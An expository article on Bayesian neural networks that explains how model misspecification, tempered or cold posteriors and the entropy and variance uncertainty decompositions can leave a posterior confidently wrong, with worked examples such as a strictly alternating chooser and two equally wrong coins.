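# Model misspecification, cold posteriors and vanishing epistemic uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks

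## What is a Bayesian neural network, and when is it misspecified?

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn an input into a prediction, instead of one fixed value for each. Ordinary training searches for a single setting of the weights that fits the data and then predicts with it. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions of all the settings that remain plausible given the data. Settings that agree on the training examples may disagree elsewhere, and the amount of disagreement is used as a measure of the model's uncertainty. This measure could help doctors interpret a machine diagnosis and help engineers decide which examples to label next.

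Write $w$ for the weights and $D$ for a dataset of $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, each an input with its output. The modeller supplies two things. The prior $p(w)$ is a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data. The likelihood $p(D \mid w) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the outputs in the dataset. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

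$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

The denominator does not depend on $w$, so the posterior is simply proportional to likelihood times prior. For a new input $x^*$ the prediction is the posterior predictive,

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw,$$

an average over all weight settings in which each counts according to its posterior probability.

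*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) explains that the negative log-likelihood is the usual training loss, which is cross-entropy for classification and squared error for regression with Gaussian noise. A Gaussian prior adds weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights. So someone who trains a standard network with weight decay already assumes the same likelihood and prior as a Bayesian would, but keeps only the weights at which the posterior is highest.

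Using the whole posterior is hard because neither integral has a closed form for a network, and modern networks have millions or billions of weights. In practice, people average the predictions of a limited number of weight settings drawn from something close to the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) simulates a ball rolling over a landscape that is low where posterior probability is high. If run long enough, it converges to the exact posterior, but each step needs a pass over the full dataset. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) used a large number of specialised chips to run HMC on modern architectures. Stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SG-MCMC) computes each step from a small batch of examples and adds random noise, so it needs far less computation but is less exact. Variational inference picks a simple family of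 distributions, usually Gaussians, and finds the member closest to the posterior in KL divergence (the expected extra log-loss from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another). It often covers only one of the posterior's many peaks. A deep ensemble is the same network trained several times from different random starting weights. Researchers disagree on whether to call this Bayesian; Arbel and colleagues describe it as a very rough estimate of the posterior that typically outperforms more careful Bayesian methods.

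### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data source and would remain even for someone who knew the source perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the source, and more data or a better model could reduce it. The most cited definition, from Kendall and Gal (2017) in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, is narrower. It describes epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data" and doesn't mention better models. Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what is measured. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a fair die. If nothing is measured, the uncertainty about a roll is purely aleatoric, but none of it is aleatoric once the die's starting position and every rotation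 are recorded, because physics then determines the outcome.

To put numbers on the two kinds, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, derived two decompositions for the same regression model, one measuring uncertainty by entropy and the other by variance. The entropy version works for classification too. There the entropy of a prediction is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely; for a continuous output an integral replaces the sum. With natural logarithms the unit of entropy is the nat. The epistemic part is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions:

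$$\underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}} = \underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_{w}[\,p(y \mid x, w)\,]\big)}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H\big(p(y \mid x, w)\big)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_w$ is an average over the posterior. The reasoning is short. Fix the weights, and whatever entropy remains in the prediction must be noise in the data. Average that over the posterior and subtract it from the total, and what is left can only come from not knowing the weights. The difference is also the mutual information between output and weights, the amount one would expect to learn about the weights from seeing the true output.

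If one member of a two-member ensemble gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on a yes-or-no question and the other gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5, with an entropy of $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats. Each member's own entropy is 0.325 nats, so the epistemic part is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$ nats. If both members instead predict 0.5, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each member's own entropy is also 0.693 nats, so the epistemic part is 0. A user who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell these cases apart, although the disagreement in the first may be a reason to collect more data, while the outcome in the second looks random.

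The variance version applies to numerical outputs, as in regression, and rests on the law of total variance:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, D)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, w]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, w)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

If two members predict means of 2 and 4, each with a noise variance of 1, the variance of the means is 1 and the average noise variance is 1, so the total variance is 2. Depeweg and colleagues used a toy problem with 750 inputs drawn from three clusters and noise that varied with the input. They found that the epistemic part (here the entropy-based version) was higher where data were scarce. Total uncertainty did not identify those regions, because heavy noise also raised it where data were plentiful.

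The two decompositions can disagree. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that variance compares only the members' means, while mutual information compares the whole shape of their predictions. Suppose one member predicts exactly 0, and the other predicts −1 or +1 with equal chance. Both means are 0, so the epistemic variance is 0. Yet a single observation would settle which member is right, and the mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two members. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) calls the entropy decomposition the most widely used, but cites work showing that its epistemic term, the mutual information, does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance.

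*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) challenges the definition of epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that disappears given enough data. Young constructs a case in which every training input is 0 and every training label is a fair coin flip, while a hidden bit decides the label at input 1, where there are no data. The mutual information between the hidden bit and the label at 1 is $\log 2$ however many training examples one collects, but observing a single label at 1 reduces it to zero. All of this uncertainty is epistemic by the standard measure, but none of it is by the "given enough data" definition, at least if "data" means more examples at input 0. Young concludes that reducibility depends on where the new data come from.

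For a Bayesian network, a simpler reason to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from its estimate is that both formulas average only over the posterior, and neither includes the true data source. The estimate is usually the disagreement among a method's samples or ensemble members, so it doesn't capture a bias they all share.

### Model class, likelihood and prior

The posterior describes uncertainty about which weights are right. This assumes that some weights are right, an assumption called realizability. It requires that the model class, the set of all distributions the model can express by varying its weights, contains the true source, and that the prior gives that source positive weight. Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, define misspecification as the failure of the first condition, where even the best model in the class differs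 from the truth. They add that it is always present to some degree, since models simplify. But people use the word for several different faults that need different remedies, and much confusion in the literature on Bayesian networks comes from failing to distinguish them.

The simplest form of misspecification is a class of functions too small to include the true function. If we fit a straight line to data from a curve, the posterior over slopes and intercepts still narrows as data accumulate, but around a line that is wrong nearly everywhere. The solution is to use a richer class of functions.

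A wrong likelihood is a different problem. Gruber and colleagues explain that choosing a model means choosing both the form of the output distribution and how its parameters depend on the input. In machine learning, the loss function sets that form, so a network trained on squared error has a Gaussian likelihood even if its user never considered the choice. Kato and colleagues give the example of modelling heavy-tailed noise (noise with frequent extreme values) as Gaussian, where the fitted distribution will not match the true one even with infinite data. The form can also be right but the noise level wrong. Suppose someone takes 100 measurements of a fixed quantity, starts from a nearly flat prior, and assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 when it is really 2. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.1, but the typical error of the estimate is 0.2, so the stated uncertainty is half what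 it should be. This mistake does not shift the posterior's centre, but some other errors in the likelihood do. *Priors Matter* (2025), a study of deep Q-learning (a method for learning the value of actions by trial and error), warns that a wrong likelihood can both misplace the posterior and shrink it at the wrong rate, even with infinite data. It cites evidence that the errors in that setting follow a logistic distribution more closely than the usual Gaussian.

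Formally, assuming the wrong shape of noise also puts the true source outside the model class, because the class consists of whole distributions, not just curves. It is still useful to distinguish a wrong noise model from a network that can't represent the right curve, since enlarging the network does not fix a wrong loss function. The likelihood can also be wrong when the source is inside the class. If a dataset contains every photograph twice and the likelihood treats the copies as independent, the posterior will be too narrow even though some setting of the weights describes the photographs perfectly.

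The prior can also be misspecified. Most Bayesian neural networks use an independent Gaussian for each weight. Fortuin (2021), in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*, argues that this prior assumes a good deal, although people use it because they think it assumes little. In high dimensions, a standard Gaussian puts nearly all its probability on a thin spherical shell. With a million weights, this makes the length of the weight vector almost certain to be within a few units of 1,000, which few people believe about their network.

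*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) gives the classical result that, in models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but more data generally cannot repair a misspecified model. The exception is a prior that gives the truth zero probability, because no evidence can raise that probability. The prior's influence is less certain to fade in neural networks, which often have more weights than training examples. Fortuin notes that many applications do not meet the conditions of the theorem behind this fading. A poor prior can therefore still shape the predictions of a network trained on a large dataset.

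### Why universal approximation does not settle the matter

A theorem shows that a neural network with one hidden layer and a suitable activation function can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed region as closely as one likes. Many practitioners would conclude that the true source is in the model class for all practical purposes, but the theorem does not guarantee this for a particular network. The required size may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, as Arbel and colleagues note. Kato and colleagues stress that training may also not find good weights even when they exist.

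The larger gap is that the theorem concerns functions, whereas a data source is a distribution. Kato and colleagues describe a road that splits in two. Some drivers go left and some right, so the correct prediction of a car's path has two peaks, but a network with a Gaussian output can predict only one. Even if the network's mean matches the true mean at every input, its predicted path is centred between the two branches.

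Missing inputs produce this situation all the time. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, acknowledge that assuming a correct hypothesis space neglects the risk of misspecification, but they treat the risk as modest for methods as flexible as neural networks. Gruber and colleagues reply that this takes for granted that every relevant feature is available and free of measurement error. If $z$ is a variable nobody recorded, then

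$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, z] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x])^2\big].$$

On the forked road, let $z$ be the driver's destination, which determines whether the steering angle is −1 or +1. The angle has almost no variance given the destination, so when the destination is unknown, the variance of 1 comes entirely from the second term. A model whose only input is the road will treat it all as noise. A two-peaked output distribution would correct the likelihood here and let the prediction represent both turns, but the model still could not predict which way a given driver will turn.

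So universal approximation shows that a large enough network can closely approximate the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that the noise model or the prior is right.

### Temperature

One common adjustment to the posterior cuts across all of these faults. Define the energy of a weight setting as its negative log-likelihood plus its negative log-prior, $U(w) = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w) - \log p(w)$. The posterior at temperature $T$ is then

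$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \exp\big(-U(w)/T\big) = \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. It is sharper, or "cold", when $T$ is below 1, and flatter, or "warm", when $T$ is above 1. If one weight setting is twice as probable as another at $T = 1$, it is 1,024 times as probable at $T = 0.1$. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, describe cooling as overcounting the data. Setting $T = 0.1$ treats every example as if it had occurred ten times, and also raises the prior to the tenth power. As $T$ goes to zero, the probability concentrates on the most probable weights, which are also the target of ordinary training with weight decay. In the SG-MCMC sampler that Wenzel and colleagues use, temperature controls the amount of random noise in each step.

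A second version raises only the likelihood to a power, $p(D \mid w)^{1/\lambda}\,p(w)$. It is common in variational inference, where it is equivalent to weighting the term that keeps the approximation close to the prior by $\lambda$. Some authors use "tempered" only for this version and others use it for both, so it helps to check the formula.

Raising a Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$ to the power $1/T$ gives another Gaussian, with variance $T\sigma^2$. A cold posterior with prior variance $\sigma^2$ is therefore identical to a likelihood-tempered posterior with $\lambda = T$ and prior variance $T\sigma^2$, as *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (Aitchison, 2020) shows.

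For example, suppose one weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe it once, as $y = 2$, with noise variance 1. The Bayesian posterior has mean 1 and variance 0.5. Cooling the whole posterior to $T = 1/4$ leaves the mean at 1 and cuts the variance to 0.125. Tempering only the likelihood, with $\lambda = 1/4$, gives mean 1.6 and variance 0.2, because the data now have four times the weight of the prior. Cooling the whole posterior to $T = 1/4$ gives the same result if the prior variance is 4 instead of 1. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) show in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that, for Bayesian linear regression, cooling the whole posterior keeps its mean and multiplies its covariance by $T$. In a deep network, where predictions are not linear in the weights, cooling can also change the average prediction.

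If the model class, the likelihood and the prior were all correct, no other temperature could predict better than $T = 1$ on average. But networks often predict best at a temperature below 1. This finding, called the cold posterior effect, drew so much attention because it suggests a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the approximate inference.

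## What does a posterior settle on when every model is wrong?

Bayes' rule compares the models in a class with one another, not with the source of the data, so the calculation is the same whether or not the class contains the source. As data accumulate, the posterior usually concentrates on the model with the smallest KL divergence from the true source. It also narrows, however large that divergence is.

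### Why the probability gathers there

Take two models $p_1$ and $p_2$ with no free parameters, and $n$ observations drawn independently from a true source $q$. The posterior odds are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio for each observation:

$$\frac{p(1 \mid D)}{p(2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(1)}{p(2)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_2(x_i)}.$$

On a log scale, each observation adds $\log p_1(x_i) - \log p_2(x_i)$. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches its expected value under $q$. Adding and subtracting $\log q(x)$ turns that value into a difference of KL divergences:

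$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p_2(x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p_1(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_2) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_1).$$

The odds in favour of model 1 therefore grow roughly as $\exp\big(n\,[\mathrm{KL}(q \| p_2) - \mathrm{KL}(q \| p_1)]\big)$.

Suppose the second model is worse by 0.01 nats per observation, so it typically gives each observation about 1% less probability than the first does. After 10,000 observations the exponent is 100, and the odds in favour of the first model are about $e^{100}$, or $3 \times 10^{43}$, to one. A prior that favoured the second model by a million to one would only lower the exponent to 86.

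This result depends on the true source only through the difference between the two models' divergences from it. Two models at 0.01 and 0.02 nats from the truth end up with the same odds as two models at 5.01 and 5.02 nats, although the first pair fits the data very well and the second fits it very badly. Near-certainty about the winning model is therefore not evidence that it describes the data well.

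The same reasoning extends to a class with continuous parameters $\theta$ (the weights, in a network). Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the approximation

$$p(\theta \mid D) \approx p(\theta)\, \exp\big(-n\,[d(\theta) - d^*]\big),$$

where $d(\theta)$ is the divergence of the model with parameters $\theta$ from the truth and $d^*$ is the smallest divergence in the class. Any region where $d(\theta)$ stays above $d^*$ loses its probability exponentially fast.

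These formulas describe the trend in the exponent. The actual exponent is a sum of $n$ random terms, so it also has a random part that grows like $\sqrt{n}$. The trend grows like $n$ and eventually becomes larger than the random part, but when two models are almost equally wrong, this can require a large $n$.

### What the theorems require

With infinitely many models, a proof also has to rule out that some poor model or other always happens to fit the sample well. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) gave the first general result, for independent data and under fairly strong restrictions on the likelihood and the parameter space. The posterior ends up on the set of closest approximations to the truth that the prior allows, which Berk called the asymptotic carrier. This set is a single point when the model is correct, and the posterior converges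 to it. It may contain several points when the model is wrong, and Berk gave an example in which the posterior never settles on one of them. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gave conditions under which the posterior converges to one point even though the model is wrong. Exponential models, a family that includes the Gaussian and the coin flip, meet these conditions under mild assumptions.

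Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to classes that no finite list of parameters can describe, such as all smooth curves. They assume that the observations are independent draws from one source and that some model in the class has a finite KL divergence from it. The second assumption fails if every model in the class gives probability zero to something that actually happens. Besides a technical condition on likelihood ratios, their two main requirements are that the prior puts enough probability on models nearly as good as the best one and that the class is not too complex. A class with too many clearly different models will contain some that fit the data by luck. Under these conditions, the posterior concentrates around the best model in the class, at a speed that depends on the complexity of the class.

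A prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the best model, measured by KL divergence, does not guarantee that the posterior will concentrate there. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) constructs examples in which it fails to do so. In some regression and classification problems, the posterior also stays on poor models for a very long time or forever, which is one reason some statisticians change its temperature.

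Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended these results to data in which observations depend on earlier ones. The KL divergence is replaced with a divergence rate, the extra log-loss per observation over a long sequence. The main assumption is that each model's log-likelihood per observation converges to a limit. Under further conditions, the posterior again concentrates where the rate is lowest. Shalizi's running example is a source of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. The models are Markov chains, which predict the next symbol from a fixed number of previous symbols. No such chain is correct, because a block of ones can be longer than any fixed memory, but chains with longer memories come closer. The posterior therefore shifts to ever longer memories as data accumulate. Shalizi's conditions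 involve both the prior and the data source, so a modeller who knows only the prior cannot verify them.

How harmful the best available model is depends on its use. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a flexible regression with Gaussian noise can recover the true average curve even if the real noise is not Gaussian. That is reassuring if only the average is needed, but not if the task is to predict a car's path on the forked road described earlier, where the average lies between the branches.

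Neural networks have no single best setting of the weights. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections gives different weights that compute exactly the same function. The posterior can then remain spread over many weight settings while its predictions become certain. *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* (2026) describes something similar for misspecified physical models fitted by standard variational inference, where the posterior collapses onto a surface whose shape depends on which parameters the data inform. The epistemic estimate depends on whether predictions differ across weight settings, so a wide spread of weights does not by itself make it high.

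### How wide the posterior is

People often read a 95% credible interval, a range that holds 95% of the posterior probability, as if it would contain the true parameter value in 95% of repeated studies. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem justifies this reading for large datasets when the model is correct, smooth, and has a fixed number of parameters. Under these conditions, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, the parameter value that gives the data the highest probability. The posterior's covariance matches the covariance of $\hat\theta$ across repeated datasets.

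Under misspecification the first half of this survives and the second half does not. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$. Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters of the best available model. The two covariances are then approximately

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n} V^{-1}}_{\text{posterior}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{1}{n} V^{-1} J V^{-1}}_{\text{sampling spread of } \hat\theta},$$

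$$V = \nabla^2_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)\Big|_{\theta^*}, \qquad J = \mathbb{E}_q\big[s(x)\, s(x)^{\top}\big], \qquad s(x) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\Big|_{\theta^*}.$$

The matrix $V$ is the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum. When the curvature is high, a small change in the parameters makes the fit much worse, so the posterior is narrow. The matrix $J$ measures how much the gradient of the log-likelihood varies between observations. Statisticians call the right-hand expression the sandwich formula because $J$ sits between two copies of $V^{-1}$. If the model is correct, $J$ equals $V$, so one copy cancels and the two covariances agree, but they need not agree if the model is wrong.

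Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a Gaussian model that assumes a noise standard deviation of 1 when the true value is $\sigma$. Here $V = 1$ and $J = \sigma^2$. The 95% credible interval for the mean extends $1.96/\sqrt{n}$ to each side, but it would need to extend $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ to contain the true mean 95% of the time. It contains the true mean only 67% of the time if $\sigma$ is 2, as in the earlier example of 100 measurements, and 16% of the time if $\sigma$ is 10. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, the interval is wider than necessary and almost always contains the true mean. More data do not help, because both widths shrink at the same rate.

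Bochkina (2022) reviews the Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models, and lists the conditions behind such results. The best parameter value must be unique and must not lie on the edge of the allowed range, the divergence must curve upwards in every direction around it, and the prior density must be continuous there. Networks with interchangeable hidden units have no unique best value, so the formulas are at most a rough guide for them. For models that meet the conditions, Bochkina describes several ways to give the posterior approximately the sandwich covariance. In large samples, a normal distribution with that covariance, centred on $\hat\theta$, leads to better estimates than the ordinary posterior.

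The repaired interval is still limited, because the sandwich formula measures only how far $\hat\theta$ is likely to be from $\theta^*$. This distance goes to zero as $n$ grows, but the distance from the best available model to the truth doesn't depend on $n$.

The blog post *Some Bayesian Finger-Puzzle Exercises* (2009) gives an example in which half the data come from a Gaussian centred at −1 and half from a Gaussian centred at +1, both with variance 1. The model is a single Gaussian with an unknown mean and a fixed variance of 1. After 10,000 observations, the posterior standard deviation of the mean is about 0.01, and the sandwich formula gives 0.014. Either way, the mean is very close to 0 and almost no uncertainty about it remains. But the true variance is 2. Even after another million observations, the KL divergence from the truth to the fitted model would still be about 0.16 nats,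 and the model would still imply that 5% of observations lie more than 1.96 from zero, when 17% actually do.

### A person who strictly alternates

The gap between certainty and accuracy is easiest to see when the true process has no randomness. Suppose a person always alternates between two choices, A and B, starting with A. The model treats the choices as independent, each with the same unknown probability $\theta$ of being A, and its prior on $\theta$ is uniform from 0 to 1.

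After an even number $n$ of choices, half are A, and the posterior is proportional to $\theta^{n/2}(1-\theta)^{n/2}$, a Beta distribution with mean 0.5 and variance $1/(4(n+3))$. For 1,000 choices, its standard deviation is 0.016. When the posterior is this narrow, the mutual information from the entropy decomposition is close to $2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$, which gives an epistemic estimate of 0.0005 nats. The table shows how these values change as $n$ grows.

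| Choices seen | Posterior standard deviation | Epistemic estimate (nats) | Aleatoric estimate (nats) | True randomness (nats) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.139 | 0.040 | 0.653 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.688 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.0005 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.693 | 0 |

By the last rows, the model's output is what we would expect after many flips of a fair coin. Almost all the uncertainty is aleatoric, and the aleatoric estimate is very close to $\log 2 = 0.693$ nats, the maximum for two outcomes. Yet anyone who knows the pattern and the last choice can predict the next one with certainty.

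Since the choices depend on each other, the relevant measure of misfit is Shalizi's divergence rate. For a fixed $\theta$ the rate is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\theta - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\theta)$, because half the choices are A, half are B, and the true source has no entropy. The minimum is at $\theta = 0.5$, where the rate is also 0.693 nats. The whole aleatoric estimate is therefore model error. A better model could remove all of it, so the decomposition has classified epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric.

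The data contain overwhelming evidence of the pattern. Suppose the modeller had included the rule "always alternate", with A and B equally likely as the first choice, and given it a prior probability of only $10^{-100}$. After 1,000 choices, the rule would be more than $10^{200}$ times as probable as the independent model. But the modeller left it out, which amounts to giving it a prior probability of zero.

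This example also shows why better coverage does not fix misspecification. Every dataset with an even number of choices contains exactly half A's, so $\hat\theta$ is always 0.5 and its real sampling spread is zero. The credible interval for $\theta$, roughly 0.47 to 0.53 after 1,000 choices, is therefore too wide. A sandwich correction adapted to dependent data would shrink its width to zero. The interval would then accurately describe the uncertainty about the long-run share of A's, but it would be even less useful as a warning that the model is wrong.

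### Two wrong coins

In the alternating case the posterior settles on a single best model, but it may not when two models are equally good. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) give a simple example in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. A coin is fair, but the model class contains only two probabilities of heads, 0.2 and 0.8, each with a prior probability of one half.

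Both models are 0.223 nats from the truth, so the log-odds have no trend. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and each tail divides them by 4, so the log-odds follow a random walk with steps of $\log 4 = 1.39$. After $n$ tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$. For 1,000 tosses that is about 32, and a surplus of 32 heads gives odds of $4^{32}$, or about $2 \times 10^{19}$ to one.

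One model has a posterior probability above 99% unless the surplus is −2, 0 or 2. Those three values occur in fewer than 8% of experiments with 1,000 tosses. In the rest, chance determines which of the two equally wrong models gets almost all the posterior probability.

The data make the prediction worse here, even as they lower the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Before any tosses, the posterior predictive averages 0.2 and 0.8 and gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is exactly right. The epistemic estimate is 0.193 nats because the two models give different probabilities. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior typically puts almost all its weight on one model, so the predicted probability of heads is very close to 0.2 or 0.8 and the epistemic estimate is close to zero.

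If the tossing continues, the surplus will return to zero now and then, and the posterior will switch from favouring one bias to favouring the other. Berk's theorem allows this kind of endless movement within the asymptotic carrier. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, calls a version of the example with a different pair of biases "Berk's paradox".

Near-ties are less contrived than exact ties and cause similar trouble. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.5036, the 0.8 model is better by 0.01 nats per toss, the same figure as earlier. After 10,000 tosses the expected log-odds in its favour are again 100, but their standard deviation is 139, so the worse model is ahead in nearly a quarter of experiments, usually by an enormous factor. The estimate $e^{100}$ is reliable only if the noise in the log-likelihood ratio is small compared with its mean,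 as it is when one of the models is true and the other is a close neighbour. With two Gaussians of variance 1, one of them true and the other 0.01 nats away, the log-odds after 10,000 observations are about 100 with a standard deviation of only 14.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, systematically studied cases where two wrong models are almost equally close to the truth, and found that Bayesian model selection "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They compared two models of a fair coin, one with a 0.42 probability of heads and the other with 0.6. The 0.42 model is closer to the truth, so the posterior must eventually concentrate on it. But with 1,000 tosses, the posterior gave the 0.6 model more than 99% probability in 14.8% of datasets. This happened in more than 1% of datasets for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611.

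Yang and Zhu became interested in coins through work on evolutionary trees. Biologists use Bayesian methods to infer from DNA which species share a recent ancestor, and the reported probabilities are so often 100% that biologists now commonly print only the exceptions. Some of these 100% results must be wrong, since different models of DNA evolution can strongly support conflicting trees for the same data. Yang and Zhu simulated DNA whose sites evolved at different rates, then analysed it with a model that assumed equal rates. Under that assumption, the true tree was only slightly less wrong than its rivals. With sequences of 10,000 sites, the analysis gave more than 99% probability to a wrong tree in 16.6% of datasets. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove that it accounts for the real cases. A rival explanation is that neighbouring DNA sites are not independent, so the models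 overcount the evidence. Yang and Zhu argue against it because the problem appears to be worse in the parts of the genome where sites should be more independent.

The two-coin example is easy to fix by including every bias between 0.2 and 0.8 in the class. The class then contains the fair coin, and the posterior concentrates on it. Grünwald and van Ommen warn that connecting the models in this way is not enough in general. For the posterior to concentrate as fast as it would in a correct model, the class has to be convex, meaning that any mixture of its members is also a member. A Gaussian regression would need to allow mixtures of any number of Gaussians as its noise distribution, which they consider impractical.

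McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, locate the problem in what the posterior optimises. Write $Q$ for any way of distributing probability over the parameters. For large $n$, the ordinary posterior approaches the $Q$ that minimises the average divergence of the individual models, whereas good prediction requires a small divergence of the averaged model:

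$$\underbrace{\int \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)\, dQ(\theta)}_{\text{ordinary posterior}} \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\Big(q \,\Big\|\, \int p_\theta\, dQ(\theta)\Big)}_{\text{prediction-oriented posterior}}.$$

With the two coins, the left-hand quantity is 0.223 nats for every weighting, so nothing keeps the posterior at an even split and random fluctuations push it to one side. The right-hand quantity is zero at an even split and positive otherwise. McLatchie and colleagues build a posterior that minimises the right-hand quantity, with a penalty for moving away from the prior. This posterior collapses to a single model only if that model is correct, and otherwise keeps a spread that more data do not remove. However, it has no simple rule for updating on a new observation.

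*Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties* tests a variational version of this idea. As the misspecification got worse, the centre of the posterior moved away from the true parameters under both methods, but the prediction-oriented posterior was wider and its predictions gave high probability to the actual observations. This is an improvement for problems like the two coins, where different models explain different parts of the data, but it would not help with the alternating person. Any average of fixed probabilities is another fixed probability, so no reweighting of the class can predict the next choice better than a coin flip.

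### What it means to condition on the model

A Bayesian can reply that nothing went wrong in these examples. A posterior gives the probability of each model on the assumption that one of them produced the data. If a coin must have a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, then a surplus of 32 heads in 1,000 tosses is overwhelming evidence for 0.8, and the posterior is correct. On this view, the mistake was made by the person who left out the fair coin. Yang and Zhu call this the "user error" position and accept that it may be legitimate. But they object that the problem has remained even though biologists have spent three decades making their models more sophisticated, and that a method of inference should not be so sensitive to the assumed model.

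The conditional reading is mathematically correct, but the coin shows how much it leaves out. A coin with a bias of 0.8 should produce about 800 heads in 1,000 tosses. The probability that it produces as few as 516, a surplus of 32 over tails, is below $10^{-80}$. The data have refuted the assumption behind the posterior, but the posterior does not reflect this because it depends only on the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The result is less probable still under a bias of 0.2, by a factor of about $2 \times 10^{19}$, so the posterior favours 0.8 even though that model also fits the data badly.

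Gelman and Shalizi accept the conditional reading and conclude that a Bayesian agent cannot discover that its model class is wrong. They borrow the economists' principal–agent problem, in which someone relies on an agent whose aims differ from their own. The principal is the scientist, who knows that the model is an approximation. The agent has a prior and a likelihood, learns only by Bayes' rule, and treats some value of $\theta$ as "the exact and complete truth". Under a theorem by Joseph Doob, it gives probability one to eventually finding the truth, even when the truth is outside its prior.

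Gelman and Shalizi point out that an agent can't simply add a "none of the above" hypothesis to cover the case where every model is wrong, because Bayes' rule would need the probability of the data under that hypothesis, and nobody knows how to calculate it. Whatever number was chosen would generally have a large effect on the posterior. In their view, Bayesian inference deduces what follows from a set of assumptions and some data. Testing the assumptions is a separate job for the scientist, who can, for example, compare data simulated from the fitted model with the real data. They describe this step as non-Bayesian.

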